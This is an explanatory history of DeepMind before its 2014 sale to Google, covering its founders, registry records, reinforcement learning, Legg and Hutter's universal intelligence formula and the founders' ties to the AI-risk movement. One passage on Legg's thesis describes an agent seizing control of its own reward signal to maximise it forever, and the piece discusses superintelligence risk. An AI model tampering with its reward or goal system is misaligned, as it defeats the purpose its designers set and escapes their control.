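# DeepMind before Google: its founding thesis, first investors and early research, 2010–2014

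## What was DeepMind before Google bought it?

DeepMind Technologies was a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn and perform as wide a range of tasks as people can. Google bought it in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. Until then it was a small, secretive laboratory with a one-page website. Its best-known work from those years is a program that learned to play Atari video games. In 2023 DeepMind merged with Google's other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

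The British company register gives exact dates for many events in DeepMind's early years. There are far fewer records from the time of what the founders intended and said to one another, and most accounts rely on what they and their investors recalled after the company had become famous.

### The founders

Demis Hassabis, a Londoner born in 1976, reached master standard at chess by the age of 13 and bought his first computer with his winnings. At 17 he was co-designer and lead programmer of *Theme Park* (1994), a simulation game that sold several million copies. He took a degree in computer science at Cambridge and in 1998 founded a games company, Elixir Studios. Its first game, *Republic: The Revolution*, was meant to simulate the workings of an entire fictional country, but it came out late and much reduced, to lukewarm reviews. The studio closed in 2005. Hassabis went back to university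 to study the brain for ideas for new AI algorithms, and in 2009 he finished a doctorate on memory at University College London (UCL). He and his colleagues had found that patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, also could not imagine themselves in new situations, which suggests that memory and imagination depend on some of the same brain processes. The official register of the company's directors, Companies House's *People for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, lists his occupation as "Neuroscientist".

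Shane Legg, a New Zealander born in 1973, came to AI through mathematics. He wrote his master's thesis on a formal theory of prediction, then worked as a software developer, including at Webmind, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's start-up. In the early 2000s, Legg and Goertzel revived and popularized the term "artificial general intelligence". Legg earned his doctorate at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of ideal learning machines. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), develops a mathematical definition of intelligence that applies to both machines and people. He then held a fellowship in finance, followed by a research post at UCL.

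Mustafa Suleyman, born in London in 1984 to a Syrian taxi driver and an English nurse, had no scientific degree. As a teenager he helped set up a telephone counselling service called the Muslim Youth Helpline. He began a degree in philosophy and theology at Oxford but left at 19. He then worked on human rights policy for Ken Livingstone, the mayor of London, and helped start Reos Partners, a consultancy that applied conflict resolution methods to social problems, where he worked with the United Nations and the Dutch government, among others. He became DeepMind's chief product officer. He was 26 when the company began, eight years younger than Hassabis.

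Suleyman knew Hassabis through his best friend, Hassabis's younger brother. By Suleyman's account, the two often talked about how to do some good in the world. Hassabis met Legg in 2009 at UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, where both held research fellowships. Researchers at the unit study learning in both brains and machines, and DeepMind took up both subjects.

All three founders still work on AI. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 and became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Legg is Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report. Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika also lead the DeepMind Institute, which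 publishes on the consequences of AGI. Suleyman left Google in 2022. He is now chief executive of Microsoft AI, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*.

### Artificial intelligence around 2010

The best-known AI systems in 2010 each did one thing. IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Watson, which IBM was preparing for a television quiz show, answered quiz questions. Researchers call such systems narrow. Engineers build a good deal of knowledge about the task into them, and little of that work carries over to other tasks.

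Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers to find useful patterns in raw data, still interested only a few groups. It won over much of the field only in 2012, when a University of Toronto network won by a wide margin in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Google was not far ahead of anyone else in deep learning. According to Google DeepMind's own history, Google Brain started in 2011, a year after DeepMind.

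Talking about AGI was riskier for a scientist's reputation than working on neural networks. AI researchers had promised human-level machines since the 1950s and had not delivered them, and in the early 2000s a researcher who used the term was likely to strike colleagues as a crank. In DeepMind's *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), Hassabis described the company of 2010 as a "tiny start-up working in a very unfashionable area". Founders have some reason to remember the odds as worse than they were, but the company's own publicity gives his account a little support. Its website, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* at the time of the sale, offered "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms" and named simulations, e-commerce and games as the first commercial uses. The quoted passage does not use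 the term AGI, which fits Hassabis's memory, though a company that wanted to keep its plans from competitors might have chosen the same words.

### Learning from reward

DeepMind built its early programs on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The program is called the agent, and the world or game it acts in is called the environment. After each action, the environment returns an observation (what the agent can now sense) and a reward (a number).

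In a simple example, an agent starts on the first square of a four-square corridor, with a prize worth 1 on the fourth. It can step left or right, and can sense only which square it is on. It has no map or instructions, so at first it moves at random. Eventually it steps right from the third square, receives the 1, and records that stepping right from there is worth 1. On a later run it steps right from the second square. This brings no reward, but it leads to a square from which the agent has already learned to get a reward, so the estimate for that step goes up too. If the designer makes a reward count for nine tenths as much with each step of delay, the estimates for stepping right settle at 1 on the third square, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the first. An agent that always picks the action with the higher estimate then walks straight to the prize.

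Solving the corridor takes only six numbers, one for each of two actions on each of three squares. In a video game, the observation is a picture made of thousands of coloured dots. No table could have a row for every possible picture, and the agent will rarely meet exactly the same one twice. A neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights, can replace the table. The picture enters as a list of numbers and passes through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The last layer produces an estimate for each possible action. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the estimates closer to the rewards that follow. Because the network computes its estimates from patterns in the picture, it can also produce useful ones for screens that did not appear in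 training. This combination of reinforcement learning and neural networks is called deep reinforcement learning, and Google DeepMind places the laboratory's first success in this field.

Research of this kind costs money for years before it earns any. A young company usually raises that money by selling new shares to investors in funding rounds. A small seed round comes first, followed by larger ones labelled series A, B and C. If the founders hold all 900 of a company's shares and it sells 100 new ones at £1,000 each, the company raises £100,000 at a valuation of £1 million, and the founders' stake falls from 100 per cent to 90. If the company later issues another 250 shares, their stake falls to 72 per cent, even though they have sold none of their own shares.

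### From Friars 2022 Limited to Google

Some accounts date DeepMind's founding to September 2010, when the company was incorporated, and others to November, when it took the DeepMind name. According to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, it was registered on 23 September as Friars 2022 Limited and kept that name until 15 November, the date of the name-change certificate in Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*. Its first director was a solicitor with a Cambridge address. That and the number in the original name suggest it was a shelf company, which a law firm registers in advance and keeps ready for a client. The founders must have decided to start the business earlier, but the register does not record when.

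The register lists Hassabis as a director from 7 December 2010 and Suleyman as company secretary from the same day. Legg did not become a director until the end of 2011, but a founder need not sit on the board, and Hassabis named all three men as founders in his 2019 essay.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Legg completes his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* |
| 2009 | Hassabis completes his doctorate; he and Legg meet at the Gatsby unit |
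| 23 September 2010 | Friars 2022 Limited comes into existence |
| 15 November 2010 | The company becomes DeepMind Technologies Limited |
| 7 December 2010 | Hassabis becomes a director and Suleyman company secretary |
| 23 February 2011 | Luke Nosek, of the Californian venture capital firm Founders Fund, joins the board; the company issues new shares two days later |
| 27 June 2011 | The registered office moves from a street in south-east London to Russell Square, close to UCL |
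| 23 December 2011 | Legg, Suleyman and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor and one of the developers of Skype, join the board |
| 28 December 2011 to 12 March 2012 | The company issues new shares on five dates |
| 28 March to 14 June 2013 | The company issues new shares on three dates |
| December 2013 | DeepMind researchers release their first paper on the Atari program |
| 24 January 2014 | All six directors leave the board, and Google's appointees replace them |
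| 26 January 2014 | Google confirms the purchase |

DeepMind's share issues give a rough picture of when money came in. Its Companies House filings from before the sale record new shares on eleven dates, from 22 December 2010 to 2 December 2013. Most of these dates fall into three clusters, in the winter of 2010–11, the winter of 2011–12 and the spring of 2013. This pattern would fit three funding rounds but does not prove them, because a company can also issue shares to its founders or staff.

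News of the sale broke on Sunday 26 January 2014. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quoted the first report, from the technology news site Re/code. Re/code's sources said that Google was paying $400 million, largely to acquire DeepMind's staff, and that its chief executive, Larry Page, had led the negotiations. Google confirmed the deal to Re/code but declined to give a price. DeepMind had already changed hands by then. Companies House records show that all six directors, including the three founders, left the board on Friday 24 January, and that an attorney with the address of Google's Californian headquarters joined it the same day. The founders kept their jobs at the company after leaving the board.

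A Google spokeswoman confirmed the purchase again on the Monday, still without giving a price. AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) put the reported price at between $400 million and $500 million. British newspapers gave £400 million, then worth roughly $650 million, which matches the top of the range in later accounts. Reporters had little information about the company itself. The Christian Science Monitor described it as two years old, when it had existed for three years and four months.

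## How did Shane Legg define intelligence before DeepMind?

Before DeepMind, Shane Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, developed a mathematical definition of intelligence, which they called universal intelligence. They published an eight-page version in 2006 as *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* and the full argument in 2007 as *Universal Intelligence*. In his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg added theorems about how close a real program could come to the ideal, and ended by asking whether building such machines was a good idea. All three works were published before DeepMind was founded, so this account does not rely on later recollections.

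### From some 70 definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter started by complaining that nobody in AI really knew what intelligence was. The usual tests were little help with machines. An IQ score compares a person with other people and would mean little for machines, whose performance can differ by many orders of magnitude and changes with the technology. In the Turing test, a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell the machine from the human. Legg and Hutter objected that to pass, a machine has to imitate human weaknesses, down to typing errors and slow arithmetic. In one such test, a human failed because a judge thought no person could know that much about Shakespeare. A pass-or-fail result also can't show researchers small improvements.

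Legg and Hutter looked for what existing definitions had in common. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, put the number surveyed at about 70. The 2007 paper opens with ten from psychologists. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, wrote of adapting oneself to circumstances. Others wrote of learning from experience, solving new problems or achieving whatever one wants in life. All of these describe someone who can succeed or fail in dealing with the outside world, which implies a goal. The stress on learning implies that the person does not fully know that world in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

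The ten definitions agree partly because Legg and Hutter picked them for taking a similar view. They addressed the other definitions one at a time. A statement signed by 52 experts, for instance, lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter saw intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and thought a machine might produce the same effect with abilities that people lack. They thought that definitions based on abstract thinking or creativity only replaced one undefined term with another.

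Legg and Hutter also left efficiency out of their definition, although several AI researchers had defined intelligence as making good use of limited time and resources. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Under their definition, an agent is not penalized for using enormous amounts of computing power, but it does score higher if it learns quickly from what it observes.

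### The formula, term by term

Legg and Hutter turned the sentence into mathematics using the cycle of action, observation and reward from reinforcement learning, with the reward taking the place of the goal. A machine may not understand instructions, but rewards can still teach it, just as a trainer can teach a dog a trick by rewarding the right behaviour. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins in each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can notice the bias and change its guess.

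V(μ,π) is the total reward that an agent π can expect in an environment μ. With a plain total, which of two agents is better can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 a round. After 100 rounds the explorer is behind by 36 to 90, but after 1,000 it is ahead by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter did not want to fix one time scale for all tasks, so they allowed only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1 over all time. The way each environment spreads out its rewards then determines how much early success counts, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

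Legg and Hutter took a "wide range of environments" to mean every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those with random events. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally in the total. Legg and Hutter chose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next number is 58. Testers mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

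Kolmogorov complexity, written K, measures an object's simplicity by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long string of random digits usually has no description much shorter than itself. For an environment, K is roughly the length of the shortest program that simulates it. This length depends on the programming language, so the definition has to specify a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

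Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, because each bit has two possible values. An environment of complexity K therefore has a weight of 2^(−K), and an agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the weighted sum of its results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ,π)

The sum runs over all the environments. A toy version with only three of them shows how the weights work.

| Complexity of environment | Weight | Agent A's result | Agent B's result |
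|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.1125 + 0.0156 + 0, or about 0.128. Agent B scores 0.0625 + 0.0281 + 0.0009, or about 0.092. B does better in two of the three environments, but A has the higher total because it does better in the simplest one. B's good result in the 10-bit environment, where A scores zero, adds less than 0.001 to its total.

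A complex environment can be easy. If it gives the full reward whatever the agent does, even an agent that does nothing succeeds. Legg and Hutter still gave such an environment a low weight. They applied Occam's razor to how simply a world can be described, and an agent has to form its ideas of the world before it knows which parts matter for reward.

### From Deep Blue to AIXI

Legg and Hutter checked the formula against agents whose ranking seemed obvious. An agent that acts at random cannot exploit even the simplest pattern, so it scores near the bottom. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it masters only chess, which is fairly complex and so has a small weight in the formula. They pointed out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

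A very basic learner scores higher than Deep Blue on this scale. It keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. It scores higher still if it remembers its last two moves, because it can then discover, for example, that an environment rewards alternating between "up" and "down". Planning ahead raises the score further. If resting at the bottom of a playground slide gives a small reward, climbing gives none and sliding down gives a larger one, only an agent that looks two steps ahead will climb deliberately.

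Legg and Hutter did not say where people would fall on their scale. Although they had distilled their definition of intelligence from what psychologists had written about people, they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, ranks highest under Legg's definition. It combines a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s with the theory of rational decisions. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with the weight 2^(−K). As observations arrive, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them well. Before each action, it considers every possible future in every remaining environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

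AIXI's place at the top is not independent evidence for the definition, because universal intelligence is a variant of an ordering of agents that Hutter had earlier constructed to fit AIXI's equations. AIXI is also impossible to build. No program can calculate K for every environment, and the number of futures to search grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. In his thesis, Legg described one usable program that researchers had derived from AIXI. It played simple games that fit in a two-by-two table, and looked eight rounds ahead.

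### What a real program can learn

Legg wanted to know whether a program that fits in a real computer could have anything like AIXI's generality. He studied a narrower task, predicting the next bit in a binary sequence, which every reinforcement learner faces in some form. He allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stopped making mistakes.

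Even under these conditions, no program can learn to predict every sequence that a computer can generate. For any predictor, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one it predicts, so the predictor is wrong at every step. This sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program that generates it needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to flip each prediction.

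Legg concluded from this that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must itself have a complexity of roughly n bits or more. If it were much simpler, the sequence constructed to defeat it would be one of those it was supposed to learn. Some predictors only slightly more complex than this minimum can learn all these sequences. A small program can learn some very complex sequences, such as a long random string that repeats forever, but it cannot learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity.

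A second theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors. Suppose a short program searches through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity n, and then prints that predictor. The program would be a very short description of the predictor, because it needs little more than the number n, which takes only about log n bits to write down. But the predictor must have a complexity of about n bits, which is a contradiction when n is large. Beyond some value of n, therefore, no such proof exists, even though such predictors exist. Legg estimated that this value was on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of mathematical system and reference machine.

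Legg concluded that no simple and fully general learning algorithm exists, and that work on very general predictors would eventually have to become "mainly an experimental endeavour". But under the strict standard of his theorems, a predictor fails if there is even one sequence in the range that it cannot learn. The sequences that cause failure also take an immense time to generate. Legg showed that one fixed, simple predictor can learn any sequence whose nth bit, for large enough n, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. That predictor would be hopelessly slow, but the result suggests that for the sequences a learner is likely to meet in practice, the main obstacle is computing time rather than the need for a very complex program.

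### A test made of random programs

No program can calculate K in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence either. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this but argued that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, which no test can confirm. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a particular list of tests, someone could design a regular sequence to pass them all. Legg and Hutter thought it better to state the ideal exactly and then look for good approximations.

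In 2011, DeepMind's first full year, Legg and Joel Veness tried to build a practical test of intelligence based on Legg's definition. Their paper lists Legg at DeepMind Technologies and Veness at the University of Alberta. A Swiss National Science Foundation grant paid for the research, so it probably continued Legg's earlier academic work rather than starting as a company project.

They called their measure the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, and generated its test environments as random programs in BF, a minimal language. Each of BF's eight symbols does one small thing, such as moving along a tape of memory cells or adding one to the current cell. The generator adds random symbols until it produces the one that ends the program. Long programs therefore come up less often than short ones, in about the proportion that the formula's weights require. This lets the testers run the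 agent in each environment and take a plain average of the results, without needing to know K.

In each cycle the environment program reads the agent's recent actions and writes out a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness added a symbol that writes a random value, to allow for chance. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, since there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish. About 90 per cent of programs stayed within the limit. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

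Most of the tests used 10,000 sampled programs. With trials of 100,000 cycles, the six agents finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses its actions |
|---|---|
| Random | By chance; its score is zero |
| Freq | Takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores what it observes, with occasional random tries |
| Q(0) | Keeps an estimate for each action after each observation and corrects the latest one |
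| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also passes credit back to earlier steps |
| HLQ(λ) | A version of Q(λ) by Hutter and Legg that adjusts its own speed of learning |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures, as a rough approximation of AIXI |

All the learning agents scored lower in shorter trials, and MC-AIXI also lost its lead because its elaborate model took longer to learn. Its score rose every time Legg and Veness increased the number of futures it simulated before each move.

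Legg and Veness had expected this order and took it as a sign that the test worked. The evidence is modest. The test could have exposed an absurdity in the definition and did not, but agreement with their expectations cannot show that it measures intelligence. The environments were also strange. Around 40 per cent of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer, and by about 30 symbols many were incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. They gave no human scores, but mentioned a related test by other researchers in which people had done no better than a simple Q-learning program. They suspected that that test's random patterns suited algorithms better than people.

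### Whose computer decides what is simple?

The choice of reference machine is the most damaging problem for the measure. A mathematical theorem limits how much switching machines can change an object's complexity. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so the change is no greater than the length of that program. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a string a trillion digits long, but in the formula for universal intelligence every bit halves or doubles a weight. If another reference machine reversed the complexities in the three-environment example to 10, 5 and 3 bits, agent B would win by about 0.141 to 0.017, even though neither agent had changed.

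In 2009 Bill Hibbard showed in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* how far the choice of machine can skew the measure. A designer can pick any environment and build a machine that runs it when given the one-bit program "1", which gives that environment a weight of one half. The designer can also make every other program start with a long row of zeros, which pushes the combined weight of all other environments as close to zero as the designer likes. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue moves from near the bottom of the scale to near the top.

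Even on an ordinary machine, a limited set of simple environments determines nearly the whole score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) states that environments of complexity 100 or less determine it almost completely, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

Hutter himself later published the strongest results against the measure. AIXI's starting beliefs, like the measure, depend on a reference machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a machine that makes AIXI believe, with high probability, that departing from a certain rule of behaviour will bring zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the rule, however poor, as long as it expects more than a very small reward from doing so, and never discovers that the belief is false. If the rule predicts only one bit in three correctly, for example, AIXI does worse than an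 agent that guesses at random. With a reference machine like this, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a version of the measure that uses a different machine. Any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, also scores close to the maximum under some reference machine.

In 2007 Legg and Hutter had already conceded that the choice of machine could change how agents ranked. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Legg relayed Peter Dayan's suggestion that agents keep their memory between test environments, so that intelligent ones could adapt to the machine's peculiarities. Legg and Veness offered some evidence that a natural choice of machine gives sensible results. BF was the first and only machine they tried, and small changes to it did not alter the ranking. They called this a single data point,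 and small changes to BF are a weak test of how a different language would affect the ranking.

These replies make it plausible that ordinary machines will not produce absurd rankings. Hibbard's machine and the ones in the 2015 paper are contrived, and Leike and Hutter called theirs unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory rule for telling natural machines from unnatural ones, so someone has to choose which machine to use. In 2007 Legg and Hutter had listed among the measure's merits that it did not depend on "any subjective criteria", but the 2015 paper, which Hutter co-wrote, called the measure "entirely subjective".

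Hibbard proposed using an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, reasoning that numbers describe much of the physical world. Legg and Veness considered going further and building three-dimensional space and elementary physics into the reference machine. In the extreme case, an agent would meet each kind of challenge about as often in the test as in reality. They thought such machines would be much harder to develop and left them for later.

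### Is a simple world more likely?

Even with an agreed machine, someone could ask why simple environments should count for more. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski welcomed the attempt to define intelligence by how well an agent makes decisions across many environments, but rejected Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. They argued that people mean very different things by "simple", and said they knew of no serious foundation for believing that simple environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. Some researchers defend the razor as a practical rule for learning from limited data, but Dominitz and Manski pointed out that this defence does not assume that the truth is simple.

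They also object to picking one hypothesis when several fit the evidence. That objection does not apply to universal intelligence, which keeps every hypothesis and weights each one. Their doubt about the weights is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter could reply that infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, and that designers of intelligence tests already treat using Occam's razor as intelligent.

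Hibbard criticised the measure but gave a better argument for unequal weights. He considered finite environments that never return to the same state, and gave equal weight to those of the same size. Every agent then has exactly the same intelligence, because environments in which the past is a good guide to the future are offset by others in which it is a bad one. A useful measure therefore has to give more weight to environments in which an agent can learn.

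That is a reason for some weighting, but not for 2^(−K) in particular. Hibbard even saw a case for giving longer programs more weight. Short programs are useful when an agent is trying to explain what it sees, but in this measure the programs are the problems it has to solve, and longer ones tend to be harder. He noted that the paper's reviewers had discouraged him from raising the point. The formula's weights are best seen as a convenient and mathematically attractive convention. If agents are to work in the real world, how often each kind of problem occurs there is a factual question that can't be settled by program length.

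### Can reward stand for intelligence?

Other critics doubted that collecting reward amounts to intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that converses convincingly by looking up every answer in a gigantic table, and John Searle had argued that a system could manipulate symbols correctly without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter replied to both that how an agent succeeds does not matter, as long as it succeeds across a huge range of environments. They argued that their measure already reflects any understanding that improves performance, and that understanding which makes no measurable difference is irrelevant to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. They said the same about consciousness and emotion.

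Legg took up two more objections in his thesis. One was that a person alone in a dark room, thinking hard about a problem, is intelligent despite achieving nothing. He replied that calling someone intelligent means that some reasonable test would reveal their intelligence, as an oral exam would for a blind person. The other was that an agent that cannot choose its own goals is only a powerful optimiser. Legg suggested that people may be in much the same position. Someone may choose to become a scientist or a rock star, but the wish for status behind the choice could be a fixed product of evolution. He offered this as a possible explanation and did not defend it.

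Legg conceded that reward does not naturally come from the environment, since pleasure and pain in people arise inside the body. But if an agent controlled its own reward, it could give itself the maximum forever, which would make the framework meaningless. Legg compared this to taking the perfect drug. He wrote that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the world and rewards the agent, but he treated that system as part of the environment to keep the mathematics simple. This is acceptable in a definition, but anyone who builds such an agent has to decide what the goal system rewards and keep the agent from tampering with it.

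### A target for the company

The formula gave one of DeepMind's founders a precise way to state the company's goal, though it didn't explain how to achieve it. The goal was a single agent that does well at many tasks it was not designed for. By this standard, a better chess computer would be almost no progress, while a program that learned dozens of simple games moderately well would be substantial progress. Legg and Veness wrote that without a more precise definition, people trying to build generally intelligent machines could not reliably measure their progress. Random BF programs were a poor test for a company that also had to impress investors, since hardly anyone could tell what an agent had achieved by mastering one. DeepMind needed a varied set of tasks that people could recognise, and found it in old Atari games.

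## How close were the founders to the singularity and AI-risk movement?

Shane Legg spent about ten years among people who expected superintelligent machines, and often feared them, before he helped start DeepMind. He had worked for one of the movement's organisers, suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and forecast human-level AI for the 2020s. Demis Hassabis shared some of the movement's assumptions without joining it. Mustafa Suleyman also worried about AI, but mostly about its effects on society.

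### Mailing lists, blogs and an institute

People in the movement used "singularity" for the point at which machines would start to improve technology faster than humans could follow. The reasoning goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine far better than people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". People who expected it and wanted to prepare for it or shape it called themselves singularitarians.

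People in the movement found one another on mailing lists in the 1990s. One of the best known lists belonged to the Extropians, who hoped to use technology to lengthen life and extend human abilities. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who wrote about threats to humanity's survival, came out of the same circles and by 2008 directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was self-taught, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. His main project became "Friendly AI", a theory of how to build a machine that would stay safe for humanity however intelligent it became.

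By 2010 much of the discussion had moved to two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and outsiders were only starting to notice it. *Singularity Summit* (2010), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, reported that readers had asked several times whether the institute deserved donations. GiveWell's writer knew of the subject only from the two blogs and from talking to the institute's president, Michael Vassar.

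The institute reached a wider public through the Singularity Summit, a conference it held every year from 2006. The speakers in 2007 included Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's AI laboratory; Peter Norvig, Google's director of research; Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal; and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose books had made the singularity famous.

Ben Goertzel, Legg's former employer, was more interested in getting such machines built. He described his efforts to Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. In 2006 Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, held a workshop on general intelligence in Bethesda, Maryland. They paid the costs themselves and charged no entry fee. Goertzel discovered there that many AI researchers had ambitions, and even projects, in general intelligence but kept quiet to protect their reputations.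 Annual conferences followed from 2008. In a comment under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a post on his blog from the end of 2009, Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew also left the term out of their papers to protect their reputations.

People in the movement disagreed about how dangerous this work was. Many around the Singularity Institute believed that anyone who built advanced AGI without first proving it safe would very probably cause the end of humanity. Five weeks after DeepMind's incorporation, Goertzel attacked this belief, the movement's best-known warning, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). He was an adviser to the institute at the time, as was Kurzweil.

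### Legg finds a name for the field

Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities at or above the human level. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, they had been calling it "Real AI", a title sure to annoy researchers whose AI was narrower but also real. Goertzel emailed friends for a better title, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but it was the best suggestion he received. Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", was less suitable because it implied that other systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds.

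*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) supports this recollection. It gives the title of the forthcoming book as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, so Legg's phrase was already in the subtitle in 2002, before the editors moved it to the front. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase before Legg, in a 1997 article on future technologies and their risks, but Goertzel learned of the article only later.

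Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's doctorate, also wrote a chapter. Legg had named the book before he began that doctorate, and its other contributors included his past employer and the Singularity Institute's main thinker.

Legg's ties to the movement continued. He won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize in 2008 and went to a London meetup of LessWrong readers. In Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg*, he listed the safety of advanced AI among his interests at the time, along with cognitive bias in financial markets.

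Even so, Legg regarded himself as an outsider to the institute. He shared its worry about AGI but disagreed with its plan. In a 2009 blog post he wrote that, from the outside, the institute seemed to think AGI so dangerous that only a single, centrally coordinated project working towards a provably correct design could be safe. He thought that relying on one such project was almost certain to fail. He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. It would develop general ideas about safety while they worked. Once a team had a promising design, the organisation would concentrate on making that design as safe as possible, whereas the institute wanted to develop the safety theory first.

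### "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?"

Legg had already set out his concern in the last chapter of his 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. He called its title deliberately provocative and the subject almost taboo among researchers. He argued that nobody could rule out superintelligent machines, and that even a small chance of them was worth preparing for because the consequences would be immense.

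Legg first asked whether machines more intelligent than people were possible. He saw no reason to think that the brain, if it is a physical machine, is the most intelligent one possible. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time could draw 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres a second and fire at most a few hundred times a second. By Legg's figures, the wires on a microchip were 20 times thinner, carried signals 4 million times faster and worked at 20 million times the frequency. Machines could also copy knowledge directly from one to another, which would make education obsolete. He conceded that none of this meant people were clever enough to build such a machine.

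Legg then considered several ways of doing it. One was to scale down AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, until it could run on a real computer. That would take a theoretical breakthrough, and nobody could say when one might come. Another was to evolve programs, using the universal intelligence measure to select which ones survived. Evolution had produced the human brain, but it had taken billions of years and a whole planet, and Legg thought this approach might fail for lack of computing power.

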